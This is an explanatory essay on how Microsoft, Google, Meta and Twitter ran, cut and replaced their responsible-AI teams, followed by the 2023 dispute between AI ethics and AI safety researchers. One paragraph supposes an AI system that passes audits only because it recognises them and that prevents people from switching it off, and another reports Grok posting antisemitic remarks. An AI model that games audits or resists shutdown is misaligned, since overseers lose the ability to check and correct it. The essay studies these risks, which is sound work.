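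In Facebook's defence, other teams already handled misinformation and hate speech, but this defence is weaker where Facebook's own ranking algorithm spreads the material. A moderation team can remove a false post, but someone has to be able to question why the algorithm showed it to so many people, and a team that can only compare results between groups is badly placed to do that.

### How a product review worked

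Microsoft illustrated its procedure with a law enforcement agency's request for face recognition. The agency wanted to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

1. An employee asked whether the proposed use might deny someone an important service such as a loan, create a significant risk of physical or psychological harm, or restrict human rights. If any of these applied, the employee reported a "sensitive use" through a central submission tool.
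2. The local Champ gathered the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, assessed the likely effects, and looked for an earlier decision on a similar case.
3. If no precedent settled the matter, the Champ took it to Aether's working group on sensitive uses. All three parts of the police request got this far.
4. The working group could pass a case up to the full Aether committee, which advised Microsoft's senior leaders. They made the final decision on new, high-impact cases.

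Microsoft refused to support the traffic stops because the technology made too many mistakes in uncontrolled surroundings, particularly with women and minorities, and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. The company agreed to a trial inside the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system more widely.

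Microsoft processed more than 200 such reviews between July 2019 and January 2021, some of them slowly. Custom Neural Voice is software that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. The panel spent over two years on it because it could restore speech to people who had lost it but could also produce political deepfakes. Microsoft fully released the software in February 2021, on condition that the speaker's consent was verifiable and that trained staff approved each sale.

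At Google, any employee could ask for a review, and the reviewers also searched planned products, customer deals and research papers for risky projects. They picked out the relevant principles, estimated the scale of the benefits and harms, and applied precedents. They might consult specialists in privacy or security, or ask the project team to test for bias and change the design. They approved the project, approved it with conditions or turned it down, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Cases that could affect several products went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers. The council could change or stop a project, and in 2020 it held back new services for reading emotions from faces.

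Google's cloud division also had its own committees. In 2019 one of them decided against a product for judging who should get credit, a market that Google expected to be worth billions of dollars a year. In 2020 a financial company asked for a custom system to do the same thing. That October the committee on customer deals voted unanimously against it, because it thought a model trained on past lending would probably repeat past discrimination, and suspended all custom work on creditworthiness. Reuters counted about 20 people on this committee, while Google wrote in its 2021 update that it consisted of four senior executives who all had to agree. The larger figure may include advisers without a vote. If all four had to agree, any one of them could block a deal unless someone escalated it.

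At both companies, the senior executives who could overrule the reviewers were also responsible for revenue. Stamos had described a similar conflict over security at Facebook. The credit decision is good evidence that reviewers could prevail when a lot of money was at stake. But the companies chose which cases to publicise and did not report how often executives rejected the reviewers' advice. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that a transparent and independent internal committee might be the best solution, but that he didn't think it was realistic.

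In 2021 Google's council considered large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. It let research continue "cautiously" and ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review. A paper on the dangers of these models had already set off the best-known dispute in responsible AI.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell leave Google

Gebru and Mitchell led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division, which was separate from Gennai's office. Gebru was known for a 2018 study with Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She and Mitchell had also helped invent model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and where it fails. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) presented model cards as a company achievement.

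In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from text collections too big to check, and produced fluent writing that readers could mistake for understanding. Google had used a language model in its search engine since 2019.

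That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. By her account, they would not say who had objected and gave her no real chance to answer. She offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and agreed to a clearer process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising Google's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect and said the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and Google had fired her.

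Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wrote in the company's defence that the paper was submitted a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, and Google had respected her decision to leave when it couldn't meet them. Members of her team replied that Google often approved papers at a day's notice. Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had led some employees to question their place at the company, and promised an inquiry.

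Mitchell then used a script to search her work account for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked the account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Company security rules ordinarily restrict insiders from copying files, generally regardless of motive. But Google did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether firing Mitchell was proportionate.

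The public accounts also do not prove that Google wanted the paper withdrawn because it was critical. Reviewers can have sound scholarly objections to a paper that is also bad for business, but Google alone decided whether its objections were scholarly or commercial. Other reviews of research were easier to defend. In 2020 Google's AI Principles reviewers let a researcher publish a paper on ways to fool deepfake detectors but withheld the model, which could have endangered the public by helping people evade detection. When a paper criticises a technology that the researchers' employer sells, however, the employer has a stake in the outcome of the review, and the researchers have no independent body to appeal to.

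Google afterwards changed how it reviewed research, assigned HR specialists to sensitive departures and more than doubled its staff retention team. It also merged dozens of research and technical teams working on responsible and ethical AI into one organisation, which it expected to grow to 200 people. In February 2021 it put Marian Croak, an engineering executive, in charge of this work. The merger gave the researchers more colleagues and a more senior leader, but it did not give them a protected right to publish.

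### Twitter publishes its own faults

In the same month, Twitter hired Rumman Chowdhury to lead its team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Users had complained that Twitter's software for cropping photographs in the feed favoured white faces. The team tested the software on pairs of pictures and published the results in May 2021. Measured against equal treatment, it favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. Twitter stopped most automatic cropping. That summer it offered outsiders a bug bounty for finding other biases in the software.

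In October the team reported that Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries it had studied, and said it did not know why. Twitter was more open about its faults than Google had been with the language-model paper, though the cropping tool was easy to give up. The ranking algorithm was central to the business, and Twitter published that finding without a remedy. Its openness also depended on its managers, and new ones laid off most of the team in 2022.

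### Persuasion without authority

Before she joined Twitter, Chowdhury helped study how such work went at other companies. The resulting paper, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021), drew on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most or all from late 2019. It excluded anyone who did only research, and some participants were recommended by other interviewees. Fourteen of the 26 pursued their projects alone. Eleven of the 26 did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs.

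The interviewees most often described organisations that acted only under pressure from the press or the law, made nobody accountable for responsible AI and judged employees by revenue or clicks. Some interviewees used the fear of bad publicity by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" They found it easier to work where reviews were part of the normal product cycle, where they could take problems to senior management, and where the company rewarded people for finding them. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels to be able to stop a system without being overruled, an arrangement that neither Microsoft nor Google had adopted.

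*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Most of the interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI, some in trust and safety teams, and four were machine-learning staff without that focus. Ali and colleagues call the first group "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for their work one colleague at a time. Product managers controlled the time and money, so an ethics worker who wanted a team to collect better data or delay a launch usually had to persuade its manager.

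The interviewees, who appear under false names, had developed ways of doing this. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Dave looked for the most influential person on each team. People could also obstruct this work without being hostile to it. Siva, a director who oversaw many automated products, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

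The staff also had trouble making their case in the terms their companies used. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restraining it, but he never saw any that was strong enough. Fairness targets were also hard to set. Engineers asked one interviewee whether they should aim for 80% or 85%, and there was often no right answer.

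People who objected to a launch without formal authority took a personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become its whistleblower, with no protection. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most committed to the work were often those who had experienced discrimination. Many participants cited Gebru as proof of the risk. The few who described a compulsory review early in product development mostly liked it. Many participants pointed to security and privacy, where such checks were already normal, as the example to follow.

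Ali and colleagues had approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The most frightened employees may have stayed silent, or the most aggrieved may have been the keenest to talk, so the interviews could understate or overstate the problems. Both studies withhold employers' names, which rules out comparing Microsoft's system with Google's. More importantly, neither study measured what happened to products or users. Staff in the two studies gave largely the same account of what was stopping them, but interviews can't show how common those problems were, or whether products would have done less harm if the same people had held a veto.

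Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

Reorganisations made this isolation worse. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. After a reorganisation, staff who relied on persuasion had to start again with new colleagues.

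## The layoffs of 2022 and 2023 at Twitter, Meta and Microsoft, and what replaced the teams

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft broke up four teams that had examined the social effects of their products. Twitter also cut its trust and safety staff by 30%. Across the industry, technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between 2022 and March 2023, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023).

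### Meta's Responsible Innovation team, September 2022

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams notice potential harms to society. It was separate from the Responsible AI team and looked at whole products as well as the models inside them. For example, PC Gamer, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the team advised Facebook Dating not to offer a race filter.

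In September 2022 Meta, formerly Facebook, disbanded Responsible Innovation, a team of about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff. Meta's shares had lost more than half their value since January, it had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Mark Zuckerberg had warned that teams would shrink. The company said it remained committed to the team's aims and would move most of the members to other jobs, but did not guarantee everyone a place, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). Six months later Meta told Bove that most of the members were still at the company and working directly with product teams.

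A spokesman told the Journal that future work would be more "issue-specific". Specialists in a subject such as teenagers' mental health may well know more about it than a general ethics team does. But a general team is more likely to raise problems that nobody has been assigned, which could easily include a race filter in a dating service.

### Twitter, November 2022 to May 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022. Rumman Chowdhury's machine-learning ethics team expected him to shut the team down and hurried to publish its research before he arrived. "We can stick a flag in the ground and say it exists," a former member told Wired, according to Business Insider.

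Twitter's layoffs began on the evening of 3 November. One member of the ethics team wrote that the company had laid off all but one person on the team, according to Gizmodo (2022). Twitter also dismissed its whole human rights team, which had investigated abuse of journalists, activists and dissidents. The company told employees by email that it was cutting staff to put Twitter "on a healthy path", but did not explain its choice of teams.

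Yoel Roth, who ran content moderation at Twitter, wrote that the initial layoffs had affected 15% of trust and safety staff, compared with about half of the company, and that front-line moderators were affected least. He resigned within days. Around 12 November, Twitter dismissed many contractors without notice. One of them, the data scientist Melissa Ingle, had written algorithms to find political misinformation in the United States, Brazil and other countries (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022, *Elon Musk fires outsourced content moderators who track hate and harmful posts*). Platformer reported that Twitter cut roughly 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors (Fortune, 2022).

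In January 2023 Twitter dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, according to *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* (Wagner, 2023). The cuts reached teams for misinformation policy, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, by then the head of trust and safety, said Twitter had spared the thousands of people who moderated content daily. She told Reuters that some of the other work had too little volume or made sense to consolidate, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitter further cuts staff overseeing global content moderation*.

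Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, obtained better figures by using its legal powers to make Musk's company, now called X Corp., disclose its staffing. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives these worldwide totals.

| Staff | Just before the takeover | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
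| Moderators on Twitter's payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Contract moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The number of contract moderators fell by only 308, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Twitter had made deep cuts to its moderation workforce in November. Twitter may have hired replacements by May, or most of the contractors it dismissed may have done work other than moderation. Sarah Roberts, who studies moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, said at the time that contractors filled many roles at Twitter.

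The engineers fared much worse. Moderators can keep working through reports after engineers leave, but someone has to update the automated detection when abusers change their methods. Losing engineers may therefore take longer to cause visible damage than losing moderators.

Twitter's median time to answer a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 to 28 for direct messages, where it relied entirely on users' reports. eSafety also cited a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, in which antisemitic tweets rose from about 6,200 a week before the takeover to 12,800 after it. The staff cuts can't explain all of that increase, because Twitter was also readmitting people it had banned, reportedly 62,000 accounts, without extra scrutiny. X Corp.'s figures call for some caution because it initially left out some of the information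 eSafety had demanded, though it had little reason to exaggerate its own cuts.

### Microsoft: from thirty people to none

A reorganisation in October 2022 left Microsoft's Ethics and Society team with about seven people, down from about 30 in 2020. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision to the team in a meeting, and Platformer obtained the audio. He described very high pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concerns about harm to society. Montgomery declined, but said the team was "evolving" and not going away, since more of its work would move into the product teams. On 6 March 2023 he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team. Their jobs were among the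 10,000 that Microsoft cut in that round of layoffs.

Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, along with its rules and reviews. The Ethics and Society team had helped designers apply those rules and had suggested new ones where none existed. One of its last projects, for example, concerned Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to turn text into pictures. In testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. The team warned in a memo that this could harm the artists and bring Microsoft bad publicity. It also questioned OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

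The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, or setting up a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. Both accounts may be accurate if Microsoft made smaller changes instead.

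The surviving review system might not have caught the harm to illustrators who lose commissions to imitations. Its tests for a sensitive use cover important services, physical or psychological harm, and human rights, and lost commissions don't clearly fit any of them. A good reviewer could still have raised the problem, but Ethics and Society had people whose job was to look for it.

Microsoft replied that its overall investment in responsible AI had grown, with more people in the product teams and a larger Office of Responsible AI, which also advocated public policy, according to Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, wrote that 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. She said Microsoft had ended the team based on its experience of which structures best spread responsible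 practices through the company, according to Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail on how it plans to regulate*. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that the total had reached 400 by the end of the year, with more than half working on responsible AI full time.

These numbers support Microsoft's claim that it had not abandoned the work. Even at its largest, the laid-off team was less than a quarter the size of the full-time responsible AI staff in May 2023. The number of full-time staff later rose by more than 70 while the total rose by 50, so some of the new full-time staff must have already been doing the work part time. The Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that the 400 people were equivalent to perhaps 300 full-time staff, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce.

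More importantly, the larger total in Microsoft's reply doesn't show that anyone took over the team's particular job. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, had seen ethical principles embedded across the company on a visit several years earlier. She told Meyer that this arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without an extra team at the centre.

### Meta's Responsible AI team, November 2023

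Meta's other team, Responsible AI, lost its separate status more gradually. It had 30 people in 2020, grew to nearly 40 and then shrank to about 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which summarises reporting by Insider. Meta merged it with a social impact team and then cut staff. The work shifted towards compliance, which one insider described as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run Meta's AI group, thought the shift was reasonable. The team published more than 20 "system cards" explaining how Facebook and Instagram chose what to recommend.

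In 2022 Meta moved its Responsible AI staff closer to its product groups. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes Meta restructuring its AI research in the same way, and Microsoft and Google making similar moves earlier, so the change was not aimed specifically at ethics work.

On 18 November 2023 Meta confirmed that it was breaking up what remained of its responsible AI team. Most members would move to the group building generative AI, and some to AI infrastructure. Reuters (2023) reported that Meta wanted them closer to the development of its core products and said they would continue to work on preventing harm from AI. Meta had laid off some members earlier that year, as TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted, but it presented the November decision as a transfer rather than a reduction.

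### Why these teams

Cost-cutting explains the timing of the 2022 cuts fairly well. Meta's revenue was falling, and Musk wanted large savings in every part of Twitter. Research without an immediate product was at risk whatever its subject, and companies also laid off technical specialists who had nothing to do with ethics. VentureBeat reported that in November 2022 Meta laid off Probability, a highly regarded 50-person group that built machine-learning tools for other engineers.

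Saving money does not explain why the companies cut or broke up these teams in particular. Microsoft's last seven ethics specialists were less than 0.1% of the 10,000 people it laid off. Twitter cut about half its employees but nearly all of its ethics team. Meta saved no salaries by moving its Responsible AI staff to other groups.

The rush to release generative AI better explains the cuts at Microsoft, where Montgomery himself gave it as the reason. Meta had disbanded Responsible Innovation, Twitter had dismissed its ethics team, and Microsoft had cut Ethics and Society to seven people before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which is often said to have started the rush. Microsoft was already hurrying to use OpenAI's models by then, and had a strong commercial reason. It later told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2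 billion a year. Meta's dispersal of staff in 2023 is easier to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT, because most of them went straight to generative AI.

A lack of formal authority also made teams easier to remove. Ethics and Society could recommend changes to Bing Image Creator, but nothing in Platformer's account suggests that it could delay the launch. The Office of Responsible AI ran reviews that Microsoft's own procedures required, so closing it would have meant rewriting those procedures. Doing necessary work did not always protect employees, however. Twitter needed engineers to run automated moderation but cut four fifths of them. Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team even though the team had turned to legal compliance.

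Political pressure was strongest at Twitter. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) quoted Chowdhury as saying that people mistook ethics teams' scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Yet her team's study had found that Twitter's algorithm generally favoured right-leaning politicians. Musk promised a moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and said he would make no major content decisions before it met. X Corp. later confirmed to eSafety that it had disbanded Twitter's existing council of outside advisers in December 2022 and had not replaced it with another such body. The reasons given at Microsoft, and at Meta in 2022, were not political.

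Cost-cutting probably prompted most of these decisions, and the teams were easy to cut because they had little authority. The cuts also made it harder for laid-off staff to continue the work elsewhere. By early 2023, postings on the job site Indeed with "trust and safety" in the title had fallen 70% from January 2022, according to figures reprinted by Recruiting News Network.

### What replaced them by 2026

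Microsoft ended up with more central control than Montgomery had suggested when talking about devolving the work. A Responsible AI Council, led by Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president, meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Crampton still leads the programme; Microsoft wrote in 2023 that she reported to Smith. Each division now has a vice president and a lead responsible for the work, alongside the network of "champions", according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*.

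Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 200 in the 18 months to January 2021. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or about ten every working day. At that rate, few can have been discussed for anywhere near the two years that the panel once spent on voice imitation. The counts don't show how often a reviewer changed a product, which would be better evidence of the reviewers' authority.

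More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Policy, engineering and research staff now maintain guidance that turns its general requirements into instructions for engineers, which covers much of what the Ethics and Society team used to do. Microsoft has also made rules for newer concerns, such as a Sensitive Interactions Policy that requires measures to stop chatbots from seeming too human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement with them. It is less certain that anyone would now argue for a group such as illustrators, whose complaint no existing rule covers.

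The same system now also covers catastrophic risk. In February 2025 Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework for AI capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks the risk of losing control of a model. The rewritten Standard directs teams developing advanced models to the same requirements, so they don't have to reconcile two sets of rules. Microsoft also added new methods for analysing threats to AI agents to both the Standard and its Security Development Lifecycle, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on them. Microsoft's responsible AI and security programmes therefore share procedures for some severe risks but remain separate.

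Meta kept reorganising the groups that had absorbed its Responsible AI staff. In May 2025 it split a large AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). That October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI unit. The unit's head, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). Neither announcement was about safety staff, but specialists whose job is to raise objections depend on such conversations, and once they are embedded in a product group they have no separate manager to defend them.

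Meta also reduced human review elsewhere. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and focused its automated systems on illegal content and severe violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful material, but said it would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. He described the recent elections as a cultural turning point towards free speech, so politics played a more visible part in this decision than in the cuts of 2022. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90% of the company's assessments of product risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still handle new and complex ones. However, deciding which cases are low-risk requires judgment, and the Responsible Innovation team had existed partly to notice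 risks that a product team might not think to report.

X kept cutting moderators after the period eSafety examined. The European Commission said in May 2024 that the company had reduced its moderation team by almost 20% since October 2023 and its coverage of European Union languages from eleven to seven. In March 2025 Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X, and in February 2026 xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX. These mergers combined a social network with an advanced AI developer, but they did not put safety staff under more independent leadership, because Musk controlled all three companies.

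The combination had already produced a failure that crossed the usual boundaries between teams. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on X. The company blamed a software update that for 16 hours had made Grok prone to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Moderators could delete the posts as hate speech, but only the people who ran Grok could stop it from writing more.

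## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, and what studies of their papers show

Preventing a failure like Grok's takes people who understand hate speech and people who can retrain a model. In 2023, while companies were breaking up their responsible AI teams, the research communities that supply these staff, AI ethics and AI safety, were arguing publicly about which harms deserved attention first.

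### Three texts from the spring of 2023

The first text was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop. It also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization".

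The open letter calling for a pause on AI development cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, in support. Gebru wrote on Twitter that the letter said roughly the opposite of the paper, the Mail & Guardian reported. On 31 March she and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. The statement blames present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. It lists the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In a passage quoted in Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published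 message* (2023), the four argued that talk of utopia or apocalypse exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines.

The third text was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when Goudarzi (2023) reported its release on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatories, along with Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of its responsible AI work after Gebru left.

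### Displaced attention, and remedies that may not scale

The ethics side's best argument was that attention to speculative risks displaces work on present harms. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. For each danger in the pause letter, they described a version that was already hurting people. In response to the letter's warning about floods of machine-made propaganda, they pointed to the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to its warning that machines would take every job, they pointed to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. A pause on new models would help none of these people. Kapoor and Narayanan added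 that exaggerating the models' power gave companies an excuse to keep them closed, which made it harder for outsiders to study security flaws.

The Future of Life Institute answered in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". It had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. It also argued that people who doubted the prospect of human-level AI still had reason to worry, because researchers had shown in 2022 that a model built to design drugs could design biochemical weapons.

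One person can care about both, as this reply says, but a legislature's time and a company's budget are limited. Kapoor and Narayanan asserted that fears of extinction had diverted resources from present harms, but they did not measure how much. Public alarm can also bring in money and attention that neither side would otherwise have had. Models have become far more capable since 2023, which weakens the charge of hype. It does not refute the argument about displacement, because work on a real risk can also take resources from other work.

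The safety side's best argument was that remedies for present harms may not work for systems that escape human oversight. The pause letter said that nobody, including the developers, could reliably control the most powerful systems. The usual remedies depend on that control. An auditor compares a lending model's decisions across groups, a regulator orders a correction, and a court awards damages. But a system that behaved well only because it recognised the audit would pass, and an order to withdraw a system would be useless if it could prevent people from switching it off. A court can compensate someone who was wrongly refused a loan, but damages would not be an adequate remedy for mass deaths.

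Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors answered that the race to build such systems was a series of decisions driven by profit, and that people could decide otherwise. On this view, a regulator that can hold developers to account today could also stop them from building something they can't control. In a related statement, the executive committee and more than 250 other members of the fairness conference FAccT said that researchers already had tools to design, audit or resist AI systems, and urged policymakers to use them fully. The argument for relying on regulation is good if the regulator can act before training finishes. It is weaker if the developers and the regulator both believe that a dangerous system is safe, which is the case alignment researchers worry about most.

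The two sides were closer on policy than their language suggested. The pause letter also asked for independent audits, liability for harm and labels on synthetic media. Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors wrote that they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had proposed them in 2021, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Gebru also signed the FAccT statement, as did David Krueger and Andrew Critch, who both work on catastrophic risk. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whom the pause letter cited, took a position that fit neither side, arguing that AI could worsen existential threats such as climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

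### Who writes papers with whom

Open letters attract the people who feel most strongly, so they are poor evidence of how far apart two research fields are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at co-authorship instead. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

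Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to sort papers into camps. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety (2,874), those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics (2,959), and those that matched both as mixed (609). They labelled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers, and dropped anyone with only one paper. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship links among the remaining 4,564 authors connected people in the same camp.

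That figure appears to leave out the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the total. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. At those rates, for every 100 links between the camps there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, inside a camp, and none of the 591 involve mixed authors. If researchers in camps of these sizes paired at random, only about half the links would stay inside a camp. The separation is therefore real, but it describes only the half of the authors who had never matched the other side's vocabulary.

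The paper's summary also states that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two communities, but the detailed results are about authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of these chains ran through the 5% of authors with the most collaborators. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share fell only to 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors who connect researchers throughout the network, so it is weak evidence about contact between ethics and safety in particular.

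The evidence on distances between researchers is also mixed. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But they connected 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

The labels could exaggerate the gap, because the keyword lists put content moderation and hate speech under ethics but jailbreaking and misuse under safety, although a trust and safety team deals with all four. A paper that matches only one keyword is also labeled pure, whatever else it discusses. The labels could also understate the gap, because a single stray match, such as "copyright" in an alignment paper, is enough to label its author mixed. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, where much alignment research appears, so they may have missed some of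 the most isolated researchers. When they tested whether their filters picked relevant papers, the language model agreed with human checkers on more than 90% of 120 decisions, but they did not test the mixed label in the same way.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether papers in each field discuss the other at all. They sorted papers by where they came from instead of by keywords. The 1,775 ethics papers are the full proceedings of FAccT and of AIES, another ethics conference, up to July 2025. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. This method avoids misplacing papers because both fields use the same terms, but it counts a paper on loss of control as ethics if it appeared at FAccT.

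Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and each paper falls into one of four modes depending on which of its scores are high. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Typical behaviour | Papers |
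|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Tries to discredit the other field | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Leaves the other field's arguments alone | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Covers both sets of concerns but avoids the conflicts between them | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Works on a shared problem and states the disagreements openly | 59 |

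Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging for shared problems but see uses for the other modes. Confrontation can expose whose evidence a field takes seriously, and disengagement lets people continue technical work. Coexistence helps to build coalitions, often through an agreement that one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment. Companies with separate teams divide the work in much the same way. In both cases, problems that belong to both groups can go unaddressed because neither takes them on.

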